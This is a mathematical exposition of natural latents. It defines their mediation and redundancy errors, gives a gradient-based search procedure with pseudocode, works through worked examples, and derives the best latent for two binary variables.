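# Finding natural latents by minimizing their mediation and redundancy errors

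## Natural latents and the errors that define them

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything several observed variables have in common, and that an observer can work out from any one of them. The usual physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas are independent given the temperature, and one can measure it in either chunk. The definition comes from John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study natural abstraction, the question of why different minds in the same environment so often end up with the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states the definition in its cleanest mathematical form. Real variables almost never have both properties perfectly, but one can measure each shortfall in bits and look for a natural latent by minimizing both.

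Those numbers are defined using four standard quantities. The entropy H(A) is the average number of bits needed to specify the value of A. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. H(A|B) is the average number of bits still needed by someone who already knows B. Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), is how much knowing B reduces that average, and it is symmetric in A and B. Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), is the same reduction for someone who already knows C, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. For two distributions P and Q over the same variables, the KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average of log₂(P/Q) under P. This is the expected number of extra bits needed to describe data drawn from P using a code designed for Q.

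### A latent is an encoder

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a 2024 post, defines latent variables more broadly than statisticians, who usually picture them as hidden causes. Given a fixed joint distribution P(X,Y) of two observables, any conditional distribution P(Λ|X,Y) defines a latent Λ, because multiplying the two gives a full joint distribution over X, Y and Λ. The conditional distribution is the encoder. Since P(X,Y) is fixed, choosing a latent means choosing an encoder.

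The running example in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* is a biased die. X is the first 1000 rolls and Y is the next 1000. The latent Λ is the bias, meaning the probabilities of the six faces. Although the bias generates the rolls, the encoder obtains Λ from the rolls, as a single random draw from the posterior distribution over biases given all 2000 of them.

The randomness in that draw matters because if Λ were instead the exact frequency of each face over all 2000 rolls, the two batches would be strongly dependent given Λ. Multiplying those frequencies by 2000 and subtracting the first batch's face counts would give the exact counts for the second batch. The batches would be dependent even though the pooled frequencies are an excellent estimate of the bias.

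### Mediation and redundancy

Mediation is the requirement that X and Y be independent given Λ. To someone who knows the die's bias, the first batch is no help in predicting the second. If mediation held exactly, the joint distribution would equal P(Λ)P(X|Λ)P(Y|Λ), so the mediation error is the divergence from that factored form:

D( P(X,Y,Λ) ‖ P(Λ)P(X|Λ)P(Y|Λ) ) = I(X;Y|Λ).

Redundancy is the requirement that either observable alone carry as much information about Λ as the two together. Someone who has studied the second batch should learn almost nothing more about the bias from the first. The factored form here is P(X,Y)P(Λ|Y), in which Λ depends on the observables only through Y, and the redundancy error is

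D( P(X,Y,Λ) ‖ P(X,Y)P(Λ|Y) ) = I(X;Λ|Y).

A matching error, I(Y;Λ|X), covers the case where only X is available.

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) work with the conditional mutual informations and note that they are equivalent to the divergences. For redundancy, dividing the true distribution, P(X,Y)P(Λ|X,Y), by the factored one, P(X,Y)P(Λ|Y), leaves P(Λ|X,Y)/P(Λ|Y). The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio under the true distribution, which is H(Λ|Y) − H(Λ|X,Y), or I(X;Λ|Y) by definition.

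Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* shows this with two latents that exist for every distribution. A constant latent has no redundancy error, since there is nothing to recover, but its mediation error is I(X;Y). A copy latent, such as Λ = X, has no mediation error, because it leaves nothing to learn about X, but recovering it from Y alone gives a redundancy error of H(X|Y) bits.

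These errors are easy to calculate for a coin, which is a two-sided die. If every bias is equally likely beforehand and each batch has 1000 flips, a large-sample approximation gives about 3.9 bits of information shared between the batches, which is the constant latent's error. The copy latent has an error of more than 700 bits, because most of a sequence of flips is noise that can't be predicted from the other batch. The bias does far better than both, with a mediation error of zero and redundancy errors of about half a bit each. The redundancy errors are this small because adding the second batch only doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so reduces the uncertainty about the bias by half a bit.

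That half-bit error stays the same as the batches get longer, while the shared information grows to about 9 bits at a million flips per batch. For a six-sided die, which has five free probabilities, the error is nearer 2.5 bits. So the errors in the standard example of an approximate natural latent are small relative to the information it explains, but not especially small in absolute terms.

### Strong and weak redundancy

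With more than two observables, X1 to Xn, one can require either strong or weak redundancy. Strong redundancy means that any single observable gives nearly all the available information about Λ. Its error for Xi is the information about Λ that the other observables add once one knows Xi. Weak redundancy means only that any n − 1 observables together give nearly all the information, and its error is what the omitted observable adds. A thermometer in any one part of a bucket of water gives the temperature, so temperature is strongly redundant. The bias of a die is only weakly redundant over 1000 single rolls, because any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate as all 1000, but one roll gives very little information.

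The strong redundancy error can be much larger than the weak one. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* reports both for 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, where the noise has half the standard deviation of the quantity. When the latent is the quantity itself, the weak error is 0.03 bits and the strong error is 2.14 bits.

Grouping observables into chunks turns weak redundancy into strong redundancy. If the first 500 of 1000 rolls are treated as one observable and the last 500 as another, each observable determines the bias reasonably well. In the 24-measurement system, the error is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the precision that all the measurements give and the precision that the available ones give. Two chunks of twelve therefore reduce the strong error from 2.14 bits to about 0.49. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend chunking because their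 proven error bounds grow with the number of observables, so two large chunks usually get a much better bound than a thousand single rolls. When there are only two observables, "any one" and "all but one" mean the same thing.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The errors defined so far allow the latent to contain noise. For example, adding the result of a die roll to the coin's bias changes none of the errors, because the roll is unrelated to X and Y. A latent with small I(X;Y|Λ), I(X;Λ|Y) and I(Y;Λ|X) is a stochastic natural latent, and the sum of the three is its total stochastic error.

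A deterministic natural latent must meet a stricter requirement, that each observable nearly determines it. The entropies H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) therefore replace the two redundancy errors, and the total deterministic error is I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y). Wentworth and Lorell derive these entropies as KL divergences, as before. They require Λ to be independent of a second copy of itself given X, which is possible only if X determines Λ. The KL divergence from this condition is H(Λ|X).

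How much harder the test is follows from an identity:

H(Λ|X) = I(Y;Λ|X) + H(Λ|X,Y).

The extra term is the uncertainty that remains about the latent once both observables are known. It is never negative, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with errors no larger. A distribution with a good stochastic latent also always has a deterministic one that is as good up to a constant factor, but this is much less obvious, and researchers did not prove it until 2026.

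The coin's exact bias fails the deterministic test badly. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, which usually determines its first four or so binary digits. Given the flips, each later digit is close to uniformly random and adds nearly a full bit to H(Λ|X). This is why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the deterministic latent as the die's bias "to reasonable precision".

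Rounding increases the mediation error. Wentworth and Lorell work through what amounts to the crudest rounding, a single bit recording whether the first batch of 1000 flips had more heads or more tails. (They describe it as the median flip.) The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that bit, nearly all of it from coins whose bias lies within 0.03 of one half. The bit is therefore an excellent redundant variable, but it is a poor mediator because it can account for at most one of the 3.9 bits that the batches share, leaving at least 2.9 bits of dependence. Keeping more digits lowers the mediation error but raises the entropies, so finding the best deterministic latent for a distribution like this one is largely a matter of choosing how many digits to keep.

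### When both conditions hold exactly

When all the errors are zero, redundancy in the deterministic sense means that Λ = f(X) = g(Y) for some functions f and g, so X and Y satisfy the constraint f(X) = g(Y). Mediation means that X and Y are independent given the shared value of f(X) and g(Y). Wentworth and Lorell point out that the converse also holds, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

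In a table of probabilities the constraint appears as blocks. Here X and Y each take four values.

| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Each value of X and each value of Y belongs to one block, and X and Y are independent within a block. The natural latent is the block label. Either observable determines the label, and the label carries the one bit that X and Y share. The constant latent and the copy latents each have an error of one bit. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains that one can also build stochastic latents for such a table by attaching independent noise to the label, but the label without the noise is always a natural latent too. In the exact case, then, a stochastic natural latent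 exists if and only if a deterministic one does.

If the table of a joint distribution has no zeros, the distribution can have an exact natural latent only if X and Y are independent, in which case the constant latent works. The coin example is far from a block table. When the number of heads in one batch is plotted against the number in the other, the probability forms a smeared diagonal band, with no gaps that would divide it into blocks. Distributions like this need the approximate theory, and their best latent is hard to guess by eye.

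### Why these latents are worth finding

Natural latents come with a guarantee about translation between agents. The post *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (May 2024) describes Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a long list of numbers. Alice thinks of the numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network whose internals look nothing like a die. If an interpretability researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, though they may encode other things too.

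Wentworth and Lorell prove the general version. Let Λ_B be any latent of Bob's that mediates between X and Y, and let Λ_A be a latent of Alice's that each observable nearly determines. Then Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's. For two observables the bound is

H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ_B) + H(Λ_A|X) + H(Λ_A|Y).

This holds because the left side is the sum of two parts: the information X gives about Λ_A when Λ_B is known, and the uncertainty about Λ_A that remains when both X and Λ_B are known. The second part is at most H(Λ_A|X). The first is at most the information X gives about Y and Λ_A jointly, given Λ_B. That joint information equals the mediation error I(X;Y|Λ_B) plus the information X adds about Λ_A when Y and Λ_B are already known, which is at most H(Λ_A|Y). In the coin example, with the true bias as Λ_B and the majority of the first batch as Λ_A, two of the three terms are zero, and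 the bias determines the majority to within 0.058 bits.

Alice's mediation error does not appear in the bound, but it matters in the opposite direction. If her latent mediates between X and Y, it nearly determines any variable of Bob's that is redundant across them. When both agents hold natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same variable up to relabelling and a few bits.

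The redundancy requirement is also unavoidable. Alice does not know which mediator Bob uses, and a copy of X or a copy of Y would be valid. For her latent to be a function of Bob's in every case, it must be both a function of X alone and a function of Y alone, which is deterministic redundancy. An earlier version of the paper relied on stochastic latents, and in the forum version of *Natural Latents* Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre for that reason. A stochastic latent can contain noise that Bob's variables need not match, so the guarantee can cover only the information the latents carry about the observables.

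The guarantee applies only if the agents agree on P(X,Y) and on how to divide the world into X and Y, and if Bob has some internal variable that mediates. Some distributions have no natural latent with small errors, so Alice may have nothing to translate.

A natural latent has to be found before it can be used. In the early examples, the latent was already known. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes picking a latent "out of the ether", such as the bias of a die, and then verifying that it passes. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests scanning datasets for three variables each of which mediates between the other two, but this can only find latents already recorded in the data. A real search procedure would take only P(X,Y) as input and return an encoder. One way to build the encoder is to resample the observables. Another is to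 adjust it numerically until the errors stop falling, which is possible because every error defined above is an explicit function of P(X,Y) and P(Λ|X,Y).

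## Writing the errors as one loss over a table of probabilities

Suppose X can take m values, Y can take n, and the latent Λ can take k, where k is chosen before the search. The joint distribution of X and Y is a fixed table of mn probabilities. For each cell (x,y), the encoder gives k probabilities, from P(Λ=1|x,y) to P(Λ=k|x,y). These must sum to 1, which leaves mn(k − 1) numbers to adjust. That is 4 numbers if all three variables are binary, and 900 if each takes ten values.

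A small k might exclude the best latent, but k never has to exceed mn + 2, which is six for two binary observables. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) shows that a latent with that many values can match or beat any combination of errors that a larger latent achieves. The paper studies the same three errors in cryptography, where they limit how efficiently two parties can turn one pair of correlated variables into another without leaking information.

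An optimizer that moved the probabilities directly could push one below 0 or break a row's sum. The standard remedy is a softmax. The optimizer adjusts unrestricted scores θ(x,y,λ), and the encoder is

P(λ|x,y) = exp θ(x,y,λ) / Σ exp θ(x,y,λ′),

where the sum runs over all k values λ′. Any set of scores gives a valid encoder. The price is that a probability of exactly 0 or 1 needs an infinite score, so the optimizer can approach a latent that is a deterministic function of the observables but never quite reach it.

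### One gradient step

The loss is a weighted sum of the three errors, with weights a, b and c that the searcher chooses:

loss = a·I(X;Y|Λ) + b·I(X;Λ|Y) + c·I(Y;Λ|X).

Each error is the average of a log ratio under P(X,Y,Λ), so the whole loss is the average of one quantity, the local cost of pairing a cell with a latent value:

r(x,y,λ) = a·log₂[ P(x,y,λ)P(λ) / P(x,λ)P(y,λ) ] + b·log₂[ P(λ|x,y) / P(λ|y) ] + c·log₂[ P(λ|x,y) / P(λ|x) ].

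Changing the encoder also changes the probabilities inside the logarithms, but their contributions to the derivative cancel. The derivative of the loss with respect to P(λ|x,y) is therefore P(x,y)·r(x,y,λ), and applying the chain rule through the softmax gives a short update rule.

```
given   p[x,y], weights a, b, c, step size s
start   theta[x,y,l] = small random numbers

repeat, over all cells with p[x,y] > 0:
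    q[x,y,l] = exp(theta[x,y,l]) / sum_l' exp(theta[x,y,l'])
    j[x,y,l] = p[x,y] * q[x,y,l]
    jx[x,l]  = sum_y j[x,y,l]        px[x] = sum_y p[x,y]
    jy[y,l]  = sum_x j[x,y,l]        py[y] = sum_x p[x,y]
    jl[l]    = sum_x,y j[x,y,l]

    r[x,y,l] = a * log2( j[x,y,l] * jl[l] / (jx[x,l] * jy[y,l]) )
             + b * log2( q[x,y,l] * py[y] / jy[y,l] )
             + c * log2( q[x,y,l] * px[x] / jx[x,l] )

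    loss         = sum_x,y,l j[x,y,l] * r[x,y,l]
    rbar[x,y]    = sum_l q[x,y,l] * r[x,y,l]
    theta[x,y,l] = theta[x,y,l] - s * j[x,y,l] * (r[x,y,l] - rbar[x,y])
```

In each cell, the last line moves probability from latent values whose loss is above the cell's average to those whose loss is below it. The move is proportional to p[x,y], so the rows for rare cells change slowly.

The random start is necessary. If every cell has the same row, Λ is independent of the observables, and r reduces to a·log₂[P(x,y)/P(x)P(y)]. This is the same for every latent value, so no score changes. An optimizer that started with all its scores at zero would therefore stay at a latent that carries no information, even if better latents existed.

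### What the weights do

All three weights must be positive, because if any were zero, the constant latent or one of the copy latents would have zero loss.

With positive weights, the optimum depends on the ratios between them. Doubling a doubles the loss from each bit of leftover dependence between X and Y, so the best latent tends to carry more information and to be harder to recover from one observable. Repeating the search with different weights gives a series of latents, and for each one, no other latent has a lower value on all three errors.

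This sweep would miss some trade-offs if the set of achievable error triples had dents in its lower boundary, since a weighted sum never has its minimum inside a dent. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran rule dents out. Given any two latents, flip a coin that is independent of X and Y, use the first latent on heads and the second on tails, and include the coin's result in the new latent. Each of the new latent's errors is the average of the two original errors, and a biased coin gives any other weighted average. So every triple on the lower boundary is optimal for some choice of weights. (This is a fact about the errors that latents can achieve. The loss as a function of the encoder's entries can still have local minima.)

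The boundary can have flat stretches, however, where the optimizer's answer gives little information about the alternatives. In one cryptographic example, X is two independent fair bits and Y is the index and value of one of those bits, chosen at random. If the mediation error is zero, the two redundancy errors sum to at least 1 bit, and every way of splitting that bit between them is achievable. When b = c, all the splits have the same loss. A slight change in either weight makes a copy of X or a copy of Y the unique optimum.

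Very unequal weights lead to two older measures of what X and Y have in common. When the redundancy errors are weighted far more heavily than the mediation error, the search approaches the largest variable that X and Y each determine exactly, whose entropy is the Gács–Körner common information. When the mediation error is weighted far more heavily, the search approaches the exact mediator with the lowest total redundancy error. That total equals Wyner's common information minus I(X;Y).

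The coin trick doesn't work for deterministic latents. The coin's result is independent of the observables, so including it in the latent adds its full entropy, up to one bit, to both H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y). The deterministic trade-off can therefore be non-convex, and a sweep over weights can miss a latent that no other deterministic latent beats.

### A compact form for equal weights

With all three weights equal to 1, the loss is the total stochastic error, and it simplifies. The chain rule says that the information the two observables give about Λ together is what one gives alone plus what the other adds. So

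I(X;Λ|Y) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(Y;Λ),

I(Y;Λ|X) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ).

For the mediation error, split the information that Y and Λ jointly give about X in two ways. It equals I(X;Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ), and it also equals I(X;Y) + I(X;Λ|Y). Setting these equal and substituting for I(X;Λ|Y) gives

I(X;Y|Λ) = I(X;Y) + I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ) − I(Y;Λ).

Adding the three lines,

total stochastic error = I(X;Y) + 3 I(X,Y;Λ) − 2 I(X;Λ) − 2 I(Y;Λ).

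In the coin example, each batch of 1000 flips gives about 4.4 bits about the bias, both batches together give 4.9, and the batches share 3.9. The formula gives 3.9 + 14.7 − 17.6 = 1.0, which matches the sum of the two redundancy errors, half a bit each.

The formula also shows which information is worth including. Each bit the latent carries about the observables adds three bits to the loss, and each observable that reveals that bit on its own subtracts two. A bit that both observables reveal therefore lowers the loss by one, a bit that only one of them reveals raises it by one, and a bit that neither reveals alone raises it by three. For example, if X and Y are independent fair bits and Λ records whether they are equal, all three errors are 1 bit and the total is 3.

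Since I(X;Y) is fixed, an encoder affects this loss only through I(X;Λ), I(Y;Λ) and I(X,Y;Λ), and the loss is linear in them. *Extended Gray–Wyner System with Complementary Causal Side Information* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) studies the set of all such triples that an encoder can produce. It shows that describing this three-dimensional set is equivalent to a five-dimensional problem in data compression, which includes the Wyner and Gács–Körner measures as extreme cases. Searching for a natural latent therefore means minimizing a linear function over this set, for which no general closed form is known.

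Each of the three errors is the dependence between two of the variables X, Y and Λ given the third, so relabelling the variables only permutes the errors. If Λ is a good stochastic latent for X and Y, then X is an equally good one for Y and Λ. The search breaks this symmetry only by holding P(X,Y) fixed while Λ varies. The total deterministic error is not symmetric, because it penalizes uncertainty about Λ but not about X or Y.

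### The baselines

The constant latent and the copies of X and Y are always available, so their errors cap the best loss:

lowest total stochastic error ≤ min[ I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X) ].

The same bound holds for the total deterministic error, because these latents have no noise and their deterministic errors are identical.

The bound is at most half of H(X), because I(X;Y) and H(X|Y) add up to H(X) and the smaller of them can't exceed half the sum. The same argument applies to Y. Two binary observables therefore always have a latent with a total error of at most half a bit.

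A low loss alone may therefore mean very little, so a reported loss should appear with the three baselines. If two fair bits disagree 45% of the time, they are almost independent, and the constant latent has a total error of 0.007 bits. If they disagree 1% of the time, a copy of either one has a total error of 0.08 bits. Both trivial latents are approximately natural, and the translation guarantee of Wentworth and Lorell applies to them. But in the first case there is almost nothing to translate, and in the second the search has only returned an observable that the searcher already had. The bound is substantial only between these extremes, and it peaks at half a bit when the bits disagree about 11% of the time.

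The baselines can also be far above the optimum, as in the table of blocks in the previous section. If the two observables share k bits exactly and each has k more bits of its own, all the baselines are k bits, but the best loss is zero.

Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran consider a slightly imperfect version of such a table, in which a fraction δ of the probability moves out of the blocks and spreads evenly over the empty cells. For any δ above zero, X and Y no longer determine any common variable exactly, so the Gács–Körner common information drops from 1 bit to 0. The errors, however, change smoothly with δ. For δ = 0.05, the errors in bits are as follows.

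| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, summed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.714 | 0 | 0.714 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 1.286 | 1.286 |
| Block that X falls in | 0 | 0.286 | 0.286 |

The block label clearly beats both trivial latents, and a search should look for results like it. It is still close to a copy of X, though, because it only merges the values of X that imply the same distribution for Y. Merging them discards only X's private noise, so the result still mediates exactly and is never harder to recover from Y than X itself.

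This suggests stricter baselines. One can merge the values of X, or of Y, before copying, and one can replace the constant with the largest variable that X and Y each determine exactly. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that these are the best possible latents when two of the three errors must be exactly zero. For the coin, merging reduces a batch of 1000 flips to its number of heads, and the loss of the copy latent falls from more than 700 bits to about 6.1. The constant latent is still the best baseline, at 3.9 bits, so the bias, at 1.0 bits, also beats the stricter baselines.

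### Fixing the latent's entropy

In *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, Daniel C proposes a simpler objective, which is to maximize the sum of I(Xi;Λ) over the observables while holding the latent's entropy H(Λ) fixed. Information shared by several observables counts several times in this sum, so a latent of limited size scores well by carrying it. Daniel C claims that, at a given entropy, maximizing the sum minimizes the mediation and redundancy errors together, so there is no longer a trade-off between them.

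For redundancy in the deterministic sense, this follows directly. H(Λ|Xi) is H(Λ) − I(Xi;Λ), so for n observables the errors add up to

nH(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ).

With H(Λ) fixed, a larger sum of mutual informations means a smaller error, and the encoder can be as noisy as it likes.

Mediation needs more care. With more than two observables, the mediation error is the total correlation that remains given Λ. Total correlation, TC, is the KL divergence of a joint distribution from the product of its marginals, and for two observables it equals I(X;Y). Writing X for all the observables together, the mediation error is Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X|Λ), and replacing each conditional entropy with an entropy minus a mutual information gives

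mediation error = TC(X) − Σ I(Xi;Λ) + I(X;Λ).

The first term is fixed and the second is being maximized. The last term, I(X;Λ), is the problem because fixing H(Λ) does not fix it. I(X;Λ) equals H(Λ) only when Λ is a deterministic function of the observables. Otherwise it is smaller by H(Λ|X), the latent's own noise, so two latents with equal entropy and equal sums can have different mediation errors. Daniel C handles this by choosing a deterministic latent with exactly the required entropy, but a finite table may not have one. For example, two binary observables allow only 15 deterministic latents, up to relabelling, so there are at most 15 possible entropies.

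The restriction also changes which latent is best when redundancy is measured in the stochastic sense. The leaky block table, again with δ = 0.05, gives an example. One candidate latent is the block that X falls in. The other is noisy. When X and Y fall in the same block, it equals that block with probability 99.93%, and when they fall in different blocks, it is equally likely to be either one. This is the encoder for a hidden fair bit that X's block and Y's block each copy with a 2.6% chance of error. Both candidates have an entropy of 1 bit and mediate exactly. The first has the larger sum of mutual informations, 1.714 against 1.656, so the proposal selects it. But its total stochastic error is 0.286 bits, compared with 0.229 for the noisy latent. The order reverses under the deterministic errors, which total 0.286 for the first and 0.344 for the second.

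So the objective is suited to deterministic latents. The equivalent for stochastic latents is to fix I(X;Λ) instead of H(Λ). The mediation error then depends only on Σ I(Xi;Λ), and so does the total of the stochastic redundancy errors, nI(X;Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ). This requires no assumption about noise.

For a deterministic latent of two observables, the total error is

I(X;Y) + 3H(Λ) − 2[I(X;Λ) + I(Y;Λ)],

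which is the compact formula with H(Λ) in place of the joint information. Entropy acts as the price of a larger latent. An extra bit is worth including only if it adds more than 1.5 bits to the two mutual informations combined. Raising the permitted entropy lets the latent account for more of the dependence but makes it harder to recover from one observable, so sweeping the entropy does much the same work as sweeping the weights.

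Daniel C also identifies the range of latent entropies over which the mediation and redundancy errors conflict. The range starts at the entropy of the largest variable that every observable determines, because a latent can grow to that size without any redundancy error. It ends at the entropy of the smallest exact mediator, because a latent can shrink to that size without any mediation error. In the original block table, both entropies are 1 bit, so there is no conflict. For two fair bits that disagree 5% of the time, the range runs from 0 to 1 bit if only deterministic latents are allowed.

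Daniel C expects this objective to be computationally easier than the two conditions themselves, and it is when there are many observables. Each I(Xi;Λ) needs only the joint table of one observable and the latent, whereas the mediation error involves all the observables at once. This difference matters most when the encoder is a neural network trained on samples. The equality constraint on entropy is awkward for gradient descent, because the softmax encoders reached during training are all noisy. We can avoid the constraint by maximizing Σ I(Xi;Λ) − μH(Λ), where μ sets the penalty on entropy. This function is convex in the encoder's entries, so a deterministic encoder always attains its maximum. For two observables, μ = 1.5 gives the deterministic encoder with the lowest total error. But a convex function can have local maxima at many different deterministic encoders, and a table with four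 values of X and four of Y has about 10.5 billion such encoders.

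## The best latent for two binary variables

When X, Y and Λ are all binary, an encoder consists of four numbers: the probability that Λ = 1 for each pair of values of X and Y. An optimizer can search this space reliably, and the answer is simple enough to check by hand. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen used this case to measure how much better a stochastic latent can do than a deterministic one. Their measurements are evidence on whether a good stochastic latent always has a deterministic counterpart that is nearly as good.

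In the main experiment, X and Y are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a single number δ determines the joint distribution.

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 1/4 + δ | 1/4 − δ |
| **X = 1** | 1/4 − δ | 1/4 + δ |

The observables agree with probability m = 1/2 + 2δ and have correlation 4δ, so they are independent at δ = 0 and always equal at δ = 1/4. A negative δ gives the same distributions with Y's labels swapped, so only the range from 0 to 1/4 matters. For each δ, Harwood and Gillen separately minimized the total stochastic error and the total deterministic error over the encoder, and plotted both minimum values.

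An earlier set of their graphs uses a parameter α, which runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for none. The notable points on those graphs fit the same family if α is the ratio of an off-diagonal probability to a diagonal one, so that X and Y differ with probability α/(1 + α). For example, the two curves meet at α = 1/3, which gives a mismatch probability of 1/4, or δ = 1/8. The curves on the later graph also meet at δ = 1/8.

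### What the optimizer found

Under the deterministic errors, the optimizer found the constant latent when X and Y were weakly correlated and a copy latent when they were strongly correlated. The switch happens at δ ≈ 0.195, where X and Y differ about 11% of the time and both latents have an error of half a bit.

We can prove that no other function of X and Y does better by arranging the four cells in a ring, so that neighbouring cells share a row or a column. If Λ differs between two neighbours, knowing their shared row or column leaves Λ uncertain, which adds h(m)/2 to the redundancy errors, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A function that is not constant must change value at least twice around the ring, so its redundancy errors total at least h(m), which is H(X|Y). A copy latent achieves this total with no mediation error.

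Under the stochastic errors, the optimizer again chose the constant latent up to δ = 1/8, with all four encoder entries at 0.5. Above that value it found a different kind of latent:

| Observables | Probability that Λ = 1 |
|---|---|
| X = Y = 0 | t |
| X ≠ Y | 1/2 |
| X = Y = 1 | 1 − t |

When the observables agree, Λ equals their shared value with probability 1 − t. When they disagree, Λ is a fair coin flip. As δ rises from 1/8 to 1/4, the best t falls from 1/2 to 0. The next table gives the optimum at several values of δ, with errors in bits.

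| δ | m | Best t | Lowest stochastic total | Lowest deterministic total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1.00 |
| 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.189 | 0.252 | 0.278 | 1.10 |
| 0.175 | 0.85 | 0.095 | 0.281 | 0.390 | 1.39 |
| 0.195 | 0.89 | 0.051 | 0.275 | 0.500 | 1.82 |
| 0.220 | 0.94 | 0.017 | 0.218 | 0.327 | 1.50 |
| 0.240 | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.111 | 0.141 | 1.28 |

Noise helps most at intermediate correlations, where both trivial latents are poor. The stochastic total peaks at about 0.282 bits near δ = 0.181 and changes little between there and δ = 0.195. The deterministic total keeps rising over that interval, then falls sharply because the best deterministic latent switches from the constant to a copy. The ratio of the deterministic total to the stochastic total therefore peaks at the switch, which Harwood and Gillen located numerically at δ = 0.194986, with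 a ratio of 1.81792.

### Reducing the loss to one parameter

Harwood and Gillen first wrote the errors for an arbitrary 2×2 table, using four parameters for the distribution and four for the encoder. Mathematica could not solve that problem analytically. They then fixed the marginals at one half and imposed the pattern the optimizer kept finding on the encoder, which left t as its only free parameter.

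The compact formula for the total stochastic error then gives the loss as a function of t.

Λ is 0 or 1 with equal probability overall, so H(Λ) = 1. Given both observables, the remaining uncertainty about Λ is h(t) when they agree and one full bit when they differ. Hence

I(X,Y;Λ) = 1 − m·h(t) − (1 − m) = m(1 − h(t)).

Now suppose that only X is known, and that X = 0. Y agrees with it with probability m, in which case Λ = 1 with probability t. Otherwise Λ is a fair coin. The overall probability that Λ = 1 is

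s = mt + (1 − m)/2,

so I(X;Λ) = 1 − h(s). By symmetry, I(Y;Λ) is the same. Substituting these into the formula gives

loss(t) = I(X;Y) + 3m(1 − h(t)) − 4(1 − h(s)).

At t = 1/2, s is also 1/2 and the loss is I(X;Y), as it should be for a constant latent. The slope there is zero by symmetry, so the second derivative decides whether the constant latent is a minimum. The second derivative of h at 1/2 is −4/ln 2, and s changes by m for each unit change in t, so

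loss″(1/2) = (4m/ln 2)(3 − 4m).

This is positive for m below 3/4 and negative above it. Since m = 1/2 + 2δ, the sign changes at δ = 1/8.

If a latent is only slightly informative, each observable alone reveals a fraction m of what the pair reveals about it. The compact formula then gives a net change of 3 − 2m − 2m per bit, which is the factor 3 − 4m. Such a latent is therefore worth having only if X and Y agree more than three quarters of the time.

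The same accounting explains why the optimizer leaves Λ as a fair coin when X and Y differ. Besides tilting the four probabilities towards the shared value, one could tilt them towards X's value in the cells where the observables disagree, or make Λ record whether they agree. In the first alternative, each observable reveals a fraction 1 − m of the information, for a net change of 4m − 1 per bit. In the second, neither observable reveals anything to leading order, and the change is 3. Both are positive throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1/4, so the shared value is the only direction in which a small departure from the constant latent can lower the loss. (Raising all four probabilities together changes nothing, because the latent is still constant.)

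### Solving for the best latent

Away from t = 1/2, the derivative of the loss is zero when 3h′(t) = 4h′(s). Since h′(t) = log₂((1 − t)/t), this is the condition

((1 − t)/t)³ = ((1 − s)/s)⁴.

Clearing the fractions gives a polynomial of degree seven in t, because s is linear in t. One root is always t = 1/2, which corresponds to the constant latent. Dividing out this root leaves a degree-six polynomial, which matches the form of Harwood and Gillen's answer. They used Mathematica to find the best encoder entry, which is the second root of a degree-six polynomial whose coefficients are polynomials in δ.

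There is a more readable version of the same solution. Set (1 − t)/t = r⁴ and (1 − s)/s = r³, which satisfies the condition for any r. Then t = 1/(1 + r⁴) and s = 1/(1 + r³), and the definition of s determines m:

m = (1 − 2s)/(1 − 2t) = (r³ − 1)(r⁴ + 1) / ((r³ + 1)(r⁴ − 1)).

For example, r = 2 gives t = 1/17, s = 1/9 and m = 119/135 ≈ 0.881, so this is the optimum at δ ≈ 0.191. As r rises from 1 to infinity, m rises steadily from 3/4 to 1, so each m above 3/4 has exactly one solution with t below 1/2. Replacing t with 1 − t gives the same latent with its two values relabelled. For m at or below 3/4, the only stationary point is the constant latent.

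Just above the threshold, the best t also moves quickly away from 1/2. Its distance from 1/2 grows like the square root of m − 3/4, so at δ = 0.13 it is already near 0.35. The improvement in the loss is tiny there because it grows only as the square of m − 3/4. A numerical search near the threshold can therefore find almost exactly the right loss but an encoder that is far from the best one.

### The case with the largest gap

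At δ = 0.195, X and Y agree 89% of the time. The best value of t is 0.051, which makes s about 0.100. When X and Y agree, Λ matches their shared value about 95% of the time. Overall, it matches each one about 90% of the time.

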